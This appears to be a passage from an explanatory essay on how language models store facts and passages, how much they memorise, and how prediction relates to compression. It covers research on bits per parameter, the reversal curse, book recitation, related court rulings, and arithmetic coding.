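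The results for facts support the idea that the edit removes what the model seldom uses. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives, among the rarest kinds tested, fell by 78 per cent. The model has to recall both kinds from its weights. If rarity can make such a difference between them, the damage to arithmetic does not show that the model was recalling the answers to sums.

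## Facts and passages that a language model stores

A model that has lost a stored sum may still be able to calculate it, but it can't calculate a person's birthday. Knowing a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help predict it, so a network has to store each birthday to know it. If all 365 days are equally likely, storing a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

No arrangement of the weights can avoid this cost. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a counting proof, which is easy to apply to birthdays. If a network has W parameters of b bits each, the parameters have at most 2^(bW) possible settings. There are 365ⁿ possible lists of birthdays for n people, and a network design that can store any of them needs a different setting for each. Therefore

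bW ≥ n log₂ 365

A million birthdays need at least 8.5 million bits, or about 530,000 parameters of 16 bits each.

The proof establishes a minimum size but not how the network stores the facts. A network could keep each birthday in its own place, as Anna keeps her products, or spread all the birthdays across the same weights. The two networks would hold the same information but work differently.

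### Keys and values

The best-known account of where a transformer stores facts concerns its MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each neuron in these layers as a key paired with a value. The key consists of the weights through which the neuron reads its input, and the value consists of the weights through which it writes its output. The layer compares the input x with every key k and adds up the values v, giving more weight to those whose keys match better:

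output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here f is a simple function that turns negative matches into zero.

The formula fits any layer of this design, including the one in the network that learned clock arithmetic, so it cannot show that a layer stores facts. Whether a layer does so depends on what its keys respond to. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 text openings that matched it best. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the matching texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

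The researchers also checked whether the word ranked highest by a neuron's value was the one that came next in the text that best matched the neuron's key. In the upper layers, the two words were the same for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual neuron. The layer therefore combines many entries to produce an answer, whereas Anna reads only one.

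Engineers have also built real tables into language models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reviews several designs that place large key-value stores inside the layers. The model uses only a few entries at a time, so the stores add capacity with very little extra computation.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind that included Neel Nanda tried to explain exactly how a model looks up a fact, in a series called *Fact Finding*. The team gave Pythia-2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes and had it state whether each played baseball, basketball or American football. Using ablation, they isolated five MLP layers, containing about 50,000 neurons, that find the sport from the name. These layers alone were right 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of athletes, but the team could not explain how the layers find the sport.

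They then argued that such an explanation may not exist. An explanation of a circuit normally breaks the calculation into meaningful steps, such as the angles in clock arithmetic. If a step in the sports network represented a general property of athletes that helped predict their sport, the network could use it to make informed guesses about athletes it had never seen, so the task would not be pure recall. In pure recall, the steps can therefore represent only general properties that don't help predict the sport, such as having the first name George, or arbitrary mixtures of individuals.

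For example, a neuron might have an activity of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some number for every other athlete. These numbers form a lookup table for that neuron. The network adds up thousands of such tables, and training has adjusted them so that the right sport gets the highest total. This description is exact, but it contains 75 million numbers (50,000 tables with 1,500 entries each), while a plain list of the athletes' sports has 1,500 entries. The neurons in a network that does clock arithmetic have tables too, but a short formula can replace them.

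Few real facts are as arbitrary as the argument requires. For example, the last part of an athlete's name alone predicts the athlete's sport somewhat better than an uninformed guess. Google DeepMind calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals. Adding an "s" is usually right, but a speaker still has to memorise "children". An explanation could cover the rule but would have to list the exceptions.

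The argument also applies only to the step from a name to the facts about that person. Choosing between a person's birthplace and occupation is a different step, and it could work the same way for everyone. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports such a step in small transformers trained on invented facts. Each person's embedding was approximately a sum of codes for that person's facts, such as London, physicist and English. The MLP selected the requested fact.

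To test this, the researchers froze the MLP and gave it embeddings that contained entirely new facts. It selected the right answers without further training, which a store of particular facts could not do. These networks combine a table with a procedure, as long multiplication does. They use about as many parameters in total as a key-value design, so the facts take no less space to store.

Large models may do something similar, but the evidence that they use a general selector is still preliminary. The Google DeepMind team's best guess is that Pythia's early layers turn a name into a kind of embedding for the whole person, and later layers extract the person's sport from it.

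### Bits per parameter

To measure how much a network can store, researchers need facts whose information content they know. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and chose their attributes at random:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
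| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | Set by the employer | 0 |

The total is about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives the same figure for its own version of the test. The city of work adds nothing to the total because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Once a network has learned where the 263 employers are based, it can work out the city of work for any number of people.

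Allen-Zhu and Li turned the facts into short biographies and varied the wording and sentence order, so memorising a particular text would not be enough. They calculated how many bits a network must hold to answer as accurately as it did. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many sizes and designs, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored 1 bit. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

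Even networks without MLP layers came close to 2 bits. Most transformers may store their facts in the MLP layers, but other parts of a network can evidently store facts too.

Junk in the training text also reduces how much useful knowledge a network stores. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, networks trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a marker to the useful texts, much like the name of a reliable website, raised that fraction to a half.

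Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model assigns probability p to a string, someone with the model can describe the string in log₂(1/p) bits, so

bits memorised = 704 − log₂(1/p)

A model that gives a string a probability of one half has memorised 703 of its 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total that each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no information about the strings. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might make a model memorise more.

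More recent measurements vary. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with the network's width, the length of each token's embedding. That conclusion leaves out the embedding table, which had a row for every name and, with nearly 50,000 facts, made up 99 per cent of all parameters. When every parameter is counted, the larger networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, which does not break the counting limit.

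*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for a small set of weights added to a trained model, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds 0.78 for networks that memorised random labels. The results depend on the kind of data and the training, so a figure of 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter is only a rough guide.

Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that follow from one another. For example, if Ann is Bob's sibling, then Bob is Ann's sibling, and if Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Cara's parent, then Ann is Cara's grandmother. With 360 or more facts, networks needed less width for such facts than for unrelated ones, but only when the researchers tuned the training carefully. With less tuning, related facts needed as much width as unrelated ones, so training may not find a rule even when the rule could save storage.

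### From parameters to training text

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If a token has about four characters and English carries about one bit per character, the training text contains about 60 trillion bits. The model therefore has room for about 0.05 per cent of the text, or one bit for every 520 tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it would have room for 0.03 per cent.

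Even this is an overestimate, because the model also has to learn grammar, arithmetic and everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this structured knowledge leaves orders of magnitude less space for random facts than the parameter count suggests.

Still, 28.8 billion bits could hold about 72,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, at two bits per parameter, and that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their estimate assumes less than one bit of knowledge per word, which is hard to check. The model is too small to hold a complete copy of its training text, but its size doesn't rule out a copy of any particular book.

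When Morris and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they were nearly full. Given more text, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones. This supports Zakai's view that a network with too much data to store has to find regularities in it. Some facts have no regularities to find, and *The Cost of Compression* (2026) accordingly divides a model's factual errors into those about facts missing from its training data and those about facts that were in the data but were stored inaccurately for lack of space.

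If arbitrary facts cannot be compressed, better training methods should not let a model of a given size recall many more of them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this on 93 models with 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Among models of the same size, scores rose by only 0.13 points a month as newer models came out, which could be chance. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if they had kept pace with scores on reasoning tests.

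Li's selection of questions biases the results towards a link between model size and score. Li compared six reference models of increasing size and dropped questions that a smaller one got right and a larger one got wrong. The scores also understate the knowledge of models that often decline to answer. Neither problem obviously explains why a model's release date makes so little difference.

### Facts learned in one direction

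A database that lists Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer can return either name when given the other, but a language model can often do this in only one direction. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. They called this the reversal curse.

Texts mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so the result of the celebrity test alone could reflect the model's training text. The researchers therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training text always gave the name before the description, the models could almost never supply the name from the description, and they gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

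This is what one would expect from keys and values. If a key responds to "Tom Cruise's mother" and its value makes the output "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely, nothing in the pair responds to her name. A printed phone book has the same limitation. It is sorted by name, so a reader would have to search every page to find the owner of a number. This result fits poorly with Guest and colleagues' comparison of networks to databases, because a database query can search by any column.

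The reversal curse is not a limit on what networks can store. Models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) removed much of the effect by training models on both normal and reversed text. LLaDA, a 2025 language model that fills in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right, did better than GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem. Basareh and colleagues trained networks on sibling facts in both directions, and the networks could apparently save space by storing the two directions together. The weakness remains for facts that appeared in only one order in a left-to-right model's training data, though a model that reasons in writing can sometimes get around it by listing candidates and checking each one.

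### Documents with answers and documents with methods

Another way to distinguish recall from calculation is to ask which training documents contributed to an answer. In 2024 Ruis and colleagues studied this in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. They estimated the influence of five million training documents on answers to factual questions and to short mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

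For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For the mathematical questions, the most influential documents seldom contained the answer and tended instead to show a method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to others with different numbers.

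Anna would depend on the page that lists 7 × 8, while Ben would depend on any page that teaches repeated addition. The result suggests that the same model stores some answers and works out others. However, influence functions give only rough estimates for networks of this size, and they trace an answer to documents without revealing the steps inside the network. A model could also learn a large collection of heuristics from documents that show methods.

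A language model stores facts slightly differently from the passages it recites. Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged both, but they place facts between recitation and reasoning, because a model can state that Paris is the capital of France in a sentence it has never read.

### Reciting books

Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of particular books open-weight models had memorised. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of doing so for about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. A better than even chance over 50 tokens requires an average probability of nearly 99 per cent for each correct token. The share of the novel was about 4 per cent for the largest version of the original Llama.

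In later work on the same model, the researchers gave it only the opening words of the first chapter, and it generated nearly the whole novel. But even the largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study. An average across many books would therefore be a poor guide to how much of any one book a model has memorised.

A model with 70 billion parameters has enough capacity to store a whole novel. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 252 billion bits, and a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 400,000 bits, or one part in 630,000. Popular novels also appear online in many copies and quotations, so their sentences occur in training text far more often than those of an obscure book. Removing duplicates from training text reduces recitation, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), but models can also piece a passage together from several similar, non-identical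 versions.

A model can reproduce a passage without having stored it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough text without duplicates, the models completed passages they had never seen about as often as passages from their training data. The unseen passages they completed must have been predictable. A model can also repeat text that the user typed in. Gan and colleagues describe a stricter test that counts a passage as memorised only if a much shorter prompt can elicit it. If a few opening words elicit a whole novel, the novel easily passes this test, and nobody could have predicted it from those words.

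### Do the weights contain copies?

In November 2025, two courts ruled on whether a network's weights can count as a copy of a work in its training data. They reached opposite results, partly because they had different evidence.

GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had produced recognisable versions of them in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November the Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the models must contain them. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as numbers in the weights, because people could make them perceptible again with technical help. It also held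 that copyright law's exception for text and data mining does not cover such memorisation.

If the model had no other access to the lyrics, their presence in its weights can be validly inferred from its output. A song's title carries far fewer bits than its lyrics, so the rest of the information must come from the weights. The court's conclusion requires only that the weights hold this information in a form that a machine can turn back into text, not that any particular group of weights spells out a verse.

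The High Court in London had ruled a week earlier, on 4 November, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Training had taken place outside the United Kingdom, and Getty dropped its claims about training and the generated images during the trial. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

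Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures. It did not argue that the weights stored them. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that a model that has never contained or stored a copy of a work is not an infringing copy, even if copies of the work helped to shape its weights.

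The London judgment therefore did not test whether an image generator can memorise pictures. Carlini and colleagues had shown in 2023 that Stable Diffusion can. They searched for the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data and recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred. That is a tiny share, but a legal claim about one of them would raise the question that the Munich court had to answer.

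The Munich ruling was open to appeal when it was issued, and in December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

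## Language models used as file compressors

The weights of a language model hold only a small part of its training text. But anyone who has the model can use it to compress almost any text, including text it was not trained on, and later restore that text exactly. The method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.

### From probabilities to bits

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns these probabilities into a short file. Suppose that a model works with only three letters, a, b and n, and we want to encode "banana". We start with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divide them among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives a 50 per cent, b 25 per cent and n 25 per cent, then a gets the numbers from 0 to 0.5, b gets 0.5 to 0.75, and n gets the rest. The first letter is b, so we keep 0.5 to 0.75 and divide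 that range among the possible second letters. If the model now gives a 80 per cent, a gets the first 80 per cent of the range, from 0.5 to 0.7. With invented probabilities for the other letters, the whole word goes like this:

| Letter | Probability | Range that remains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.00 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.32 |
| n | 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.00 |
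| a | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.68 | 0.32 |
| n | 0.8 | 0.616 to 0.68 | 0.32 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.616 to 0.6736 | 0.15 |

Any number in the last range now stands for "banana". To write one in bits, we repeatedly halve the range from 0 to 1, writing 1 when we keep the upper half and 0 when we keep the lower. The bits 10100 lead to the numbers from 0.625 to 0.65625, which all lie in the last range, so five bits are enough to store "banana", compared with 48 in an ordinary text file.

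The recipient needs the same model. It gives the same probabilities for the first letter, and 0.625 falls in the range for b. The recipient writes down b, asks the model for the next probabilities and continues until all six letters are there. (The file also has to indicate where the word ends.)

A letter with probability p shrinks the range to a fraction p of its size, which costs −log₂ p bits. The length of the file is therefore about

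Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and never more than two bits above this sum if the arithmetic is exact. A bad prediction makes the file longer but does not introduce errors. If the model had given b a probability of 1 in 1,000, that letter would have cost 10 bits instead of 2, and the recipient would still have read "banana".

Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that the loss in language-model training is this same sum divided by the number of tokens. Training a model to predict text is therefore training it to compress text.

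### A text model that compresses pictures

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text. To let it read images, the researchers converted each pixel's brightness into a text character and separately stored the one bit per pixel that did not fit.

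The models received 2,048 bytes at a time and their weights stayed fixed, so they could adapt to pictures only by picking up regularities from earlier in the same piece. The figures below are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Pictures | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
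| PNG, a picture format | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for pictures and 16.4 per cent for speech. By either set of figures, a model trained on text beat formats designed for pictures and sound. Those formats performed below their best in this test, since LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, also beat both of them slightly, but Chinchilla was still clearly better than LZMA2.

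The result for Wikipedia is harder to interpret because Chinchilla may have recalled some passages from its training text, which included Wikipedia. Recall is a much less likely explanation for its results on the pictures and speech. The small transformer, trained only on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file, more than doubled the size of the pictures because it kept giving low probabilities to the data that came next.

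No model could shrink random data, and Chinchilla's version came out 0.8 per cent longer than the original.

### Counting the model's own size

The ranking reverses in the last column of the table, which includes the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending a gigabyte of Wikipedia with the model needed to decompress it means sending 140 times as much data as the plain text. The transformer with 3.2 million parameters has the best result in this column.

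Whether to count the model's size as part of the compressed size depends on the purpose. Two people who both have Chinchilla need not send it with each file, just as people don't send a copy of gzip. But a comparison that leaves out the model's size is easy to rig. A "compressor" that contains the whole Wikipedia file is a lookup table with one entry, and it can beat every other compressor on that file by reducing it to a single bit. One way to prevent this is to count the size of the table, as the term L(M) does in the description length L(M) + L(D|M). The other is to test on text that did not exist when the model was trained.

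A large model can also save space overall, even counting its own size, if there is enough data to compress. For each gigabyte of Wikipedia, Chinchilla's compressed output is 0.147 gigabytes smaller than LZMA2's. At that rate, Chinchilla would overtake LZMA2 after about 950 gigabytes of similar text, even with the model's own 140 gigabytes included. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes and found that the best model size depended on the amount of data. Beyond that size, extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

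The sender can also avoid sending the weights. Sender and recipient start with identical untrained networks, and both train them on each part of the text once it has been sent and decoded. The networks stay identical, so the sender only has to send the coded text and the training program. Both sides have to do the whole training run, but for large networks the total sent is usually much shorter than it would be with the weights included. The size of the weights file is therefore a poor guide to how much information the weights contain, as it also was for the network that learned clock arithmetic.

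### Making a file compressor write

The conversion also works in reverse. To get predictions from gzip, one adds each possible next character to the text and compresses the result. A character that adds few bits counts as likely:

p(next character) ∝ 2^(−extra bits)

If adding "e" to a text lengthens its gzip-compressed file by 2 bits and adding "q" lengthens it by 6, then the implied probability of "e" is 16 times that of "q". Choosing each next character at random with these probabilities turns gzip into a text generator.

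Delétang and colleagues gave gzip 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords and used it to generate the next 100 bytes. The output included strings such as "are nombban hm". The language model Chinchilla continued the same article with "she may elect to sit in the House as a life peer". Both produced incoherent continuations of images, though Chinchilla's looked less noisy.

Part of the difference comes from the procedure. Gzip saves space by giving short codes to whole strings that have occurred before, and a test that adds one character at a time often misses the saving. The researchers also note that good compression does not guarantee good writing, because small errors build up when a model continues from its own output.

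A compressor that always found the shortest program for producing its data would also be a nearly perfect predictor. Compared with any other predictor a computer can run, it would need at most as many extra bits as that predictor's program contains, however long the data. No such compressor can exist, because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

Predictors and compressors are therefore equivalent in the strong sense that each can be recovered from the other, so they hold the same information. But the conversion uses only gzip's file lengths and Chinchilla's probabilities. It doesn't depend on how either program produces them, so it would work equally well for a table that lists how often each letter follows every other letter.

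### Three things called compression

People who call a language model a compressor may mean any of three things.

| What gets shorter | Where the short version is | What can be restored |
|---|---|---|
| Any text, coded with a finished model | In a separate file | Everything |
| The training text | In the weights | Some passages and facts, and much of the general pattern |
| The text that the model is reading | In the activations | Whatever the model has kept for its predictions |

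The mathematical equivalence between prediction and compression applies only to coding text with a trained model. Zakai's argument that a network must compress its data because the data will not fit, and Chiang's comparison with a JPEG, are both about the weights. The claim that models generalise because they discard detail involves the activations.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for another. Chinchilla compressed speech well, but that doesn't mean its weights contained recordings. And a network's weights may be much smaller than its training text even if its activations keep every detail of a particular sentence.

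The description length does, however, include both the coded text and the stored weights. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned in the previous section learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If it codes its training text at one bit per character, the coded file takes up another 7.5 terabytes. Together, the weights and the coded file can reproduce the text exactly, so they are a lossless compression to about an eighth of the original size. The weights are only 0.2 per cent of the total, and on their own they are lossy, like the rule "repeat ABC 1,000 times" without its list of corrections.

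### Compression and test scores

If compression and ability go together, models that compress text into fewer bits should do better on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 models and 12 benchmarks in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character rather than bits per token, because models split text into tokens differently. For each subject they used about 100 million characters of text, taken from web pages for general knowledge, Python code for programming and papers for mathematics. They chose the newest text available to reduce the chance that it was in a model's training data.

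The average score rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and a model's score was typically about 3 percentage points off the line. Even models with unusual designs were close to the line. The correlation was much weaker when the compressed text did not match the test, for example when the text was ordinary web pages and the test was mathematics.

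Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They also gave unusually high probabilities to the wording of the test questions, so Huang and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained on some of the questions and excluded these models from the calculation. Anna would stand out in such a study in the same way, because memorised answers raise her test score without helping her to compress new mathematics papers.

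The correlation between compression and average test scores does not establish that compression causes ability, because models with more parameters and more training data tend to be better at both. "Intelligence" here means an average test score, so the correlation supports a much weaker claim than OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that good enough prediction requires understanding.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked at activations instead. They estimated how much information a model's activations contain about the text it has read, which they call complexity, and how much they contain about the text that follows, which they call expressivity. Then

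optimality = expressivity / complexity

A model scores high if it keeps little information that is useless for prediction. For example, to choose the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", it has to keep the fact that "keys" is plural, but not that the other noun was "cabinet" rather than "drawer".

During training, the activations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model first gained information about upcoming text, then slowly lost information about the text already read. The second phase began as the loss was levelling off, so the model had made most of its progress in compressing text before it began to discard detail. The 1-billion-parameter version never discarded much.

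Across 47 models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, while expressivity alone had almost none. The link with optimality is much weaker than the one Huang and colleagues found, and it did not hold for instruction-following tests. The estimates are also rough. Long passages rarely occur twice, so most estimates relate the activations to single tokens. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which small networks generalised without a phase of discarding detail.

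In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that a lossless format memorises like a lookup table, while a lossy one has to abstract. Neither claim is generally true. Chiang's calculator file is lossless and contains the rules of arithmetic, and a store that keeps only every tenth example is lossy but abstracts nothing. Abstraction depends on which details a system drops and whether what remains applies to new cases.

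People seem to discard less detail than they could. In 2025 Shani and colleagues compared how language models and people group words into categories such as birds and furniture. The models' groups broadly matched people's, but the models captured less of the finer distinctions, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's measure, which weighs compactness against lost detail, the models were more efficient than the people, so the most efficient compression is not the best one if human categories are the standard.

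### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using compression to track the progress of AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as training a compressor. Pachocki regards most other methods as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and wants AI companies to base shared safety standards on perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits needed to encode a token using the model, so it measures compression directly.

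OpenAI tested its models on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the tokens are comparable, the third model would compress the same code into a file 23 per cent smaller than GPT-3.5 would.

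Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests instead that the sudden drop may be OpenAI catching up after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining. The two readings agree on the measurements but differ on whether the new pace will last.

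The slow part of the curve is more relevant to the question of equivalence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason in writing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

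In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, even among reasoning models with public weights whose base versions had the same perplexity. The uncertainty range is 35 to 75 per cent, and the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

According to overfeed.news, written reasoning does not reduce perplexity. A model may need many written steps to multiply two long numbers correctly, but perplexity measures how well it predicts each token immediately. METR has suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this difference as a possible reason why perplexity suddenly began improving faster while general capability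 indices did not.

### JPEG or concentrate

Chiang compares the weights to a JPEG and the web to the original photograph. The comparison explains one kind of error well. A JPEG drops fine differences in colour because people hardly see them, and an MP3 drops sounds that people can't hear. Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle might therefore lose the whole signal. Training a language model similarly favours whatever helps to predict text. An obscure person's birthday makes almost no difference to the average loss, so the weights may not hold it, even though it is all that a user who asks for it wants.

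The word "blurry" fits less well, because a JPEG loses detail across the whole picture. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce much of the first Harry Potter novel word for word, but very little of most other books. A network that has learned to multiply can also answer multiplication questions that were not in its training data, while a JPEG cannot show what was outside the frame of the photograph.

Lance Fortnow's alternative comparison on the blog Computational Complexity, orange juice concentrate, has an exact counterpart in arithmetic coding. The model is the concentrate and the coded file is the water. The decoder turns the original coded file back into the original text. If it is given random bits instead, it produces a new text, and each possible text comes up with the probability the model assigns to it, which is the same as having the model write. In the "banana" example, any number from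 0.75 upwards would have produced a word that begins with n.

A reader of the blog defended the JPEG comparison by treating the original picture as the knowledge in the training text, not its exact wording. A new article that explains the topic correctly is then a good copy. This is a fair reply for encyclopedia articles, where the two comparisons differ little. They differ more when only one answer is right. Fresh water turns concentrate into good juice, but a birthday filled in at random is wrong even if the date is plausible. The JPEG is therefore the better comparison for a fact or a quotation, and the concentrate is better for an essay or an explanation.

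Fortnow expected mistakes for a different reason. No algorithm can find the ideal program, and a usable program also has to be fast. Such a program could work in many ways, so comparing a model to concentrate, like comparing it to a JPEG, doesn't show how the model works.

### Equal rates

When Delétang and colleagues included the compressor's own size in the results, LZMA2 reduced the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 23.0 per cent of its original size and a transformer with 800,000 parameters reduced it to 21.9 per cent. LZMA2 replaces strings that have occurred before with short references, while the transformer uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next character. The Wikipedia results are too close to show this difference, but it is clear from the results for the pictures, which LZMA2 reduced to 57.9 per cent and the transformer expanded to 185.3 per cent.

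Two models can make different predictions even when they compress the same text at the same rate. Suppose one model gives each of two tokens a probability of one half, so encoding them takes 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Another gives the first token a probability of one and the second a probability of one quarter, which takes 0 + 2 = 2 bits.

Two models could also make identical predictions for every text and still work differently. Anna and Ben are both certain of all 121 products in the school test, so either could encode the right answers in zero bits, given the questions. Finding out which of them recalls the answers would still require a test such as ablation.

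## Kepler's laws, a stenographer's shorthand, and when compression is understanding

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the planets' positions in the sky. Johannes Kepler then found three laws that fit the records. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period in years equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, counting the Earth's distance as 1. Venus's average distance is 0.723, so it orbits the Sun in 0.615 years, or about 225 days.

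Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with an imaginary stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The copy is much shorter and loses no information, but the stenographer has learned nothing about the planets. Unlike the stenographer, Kepler could use a few observations of Venus to work out where it would be on later days.

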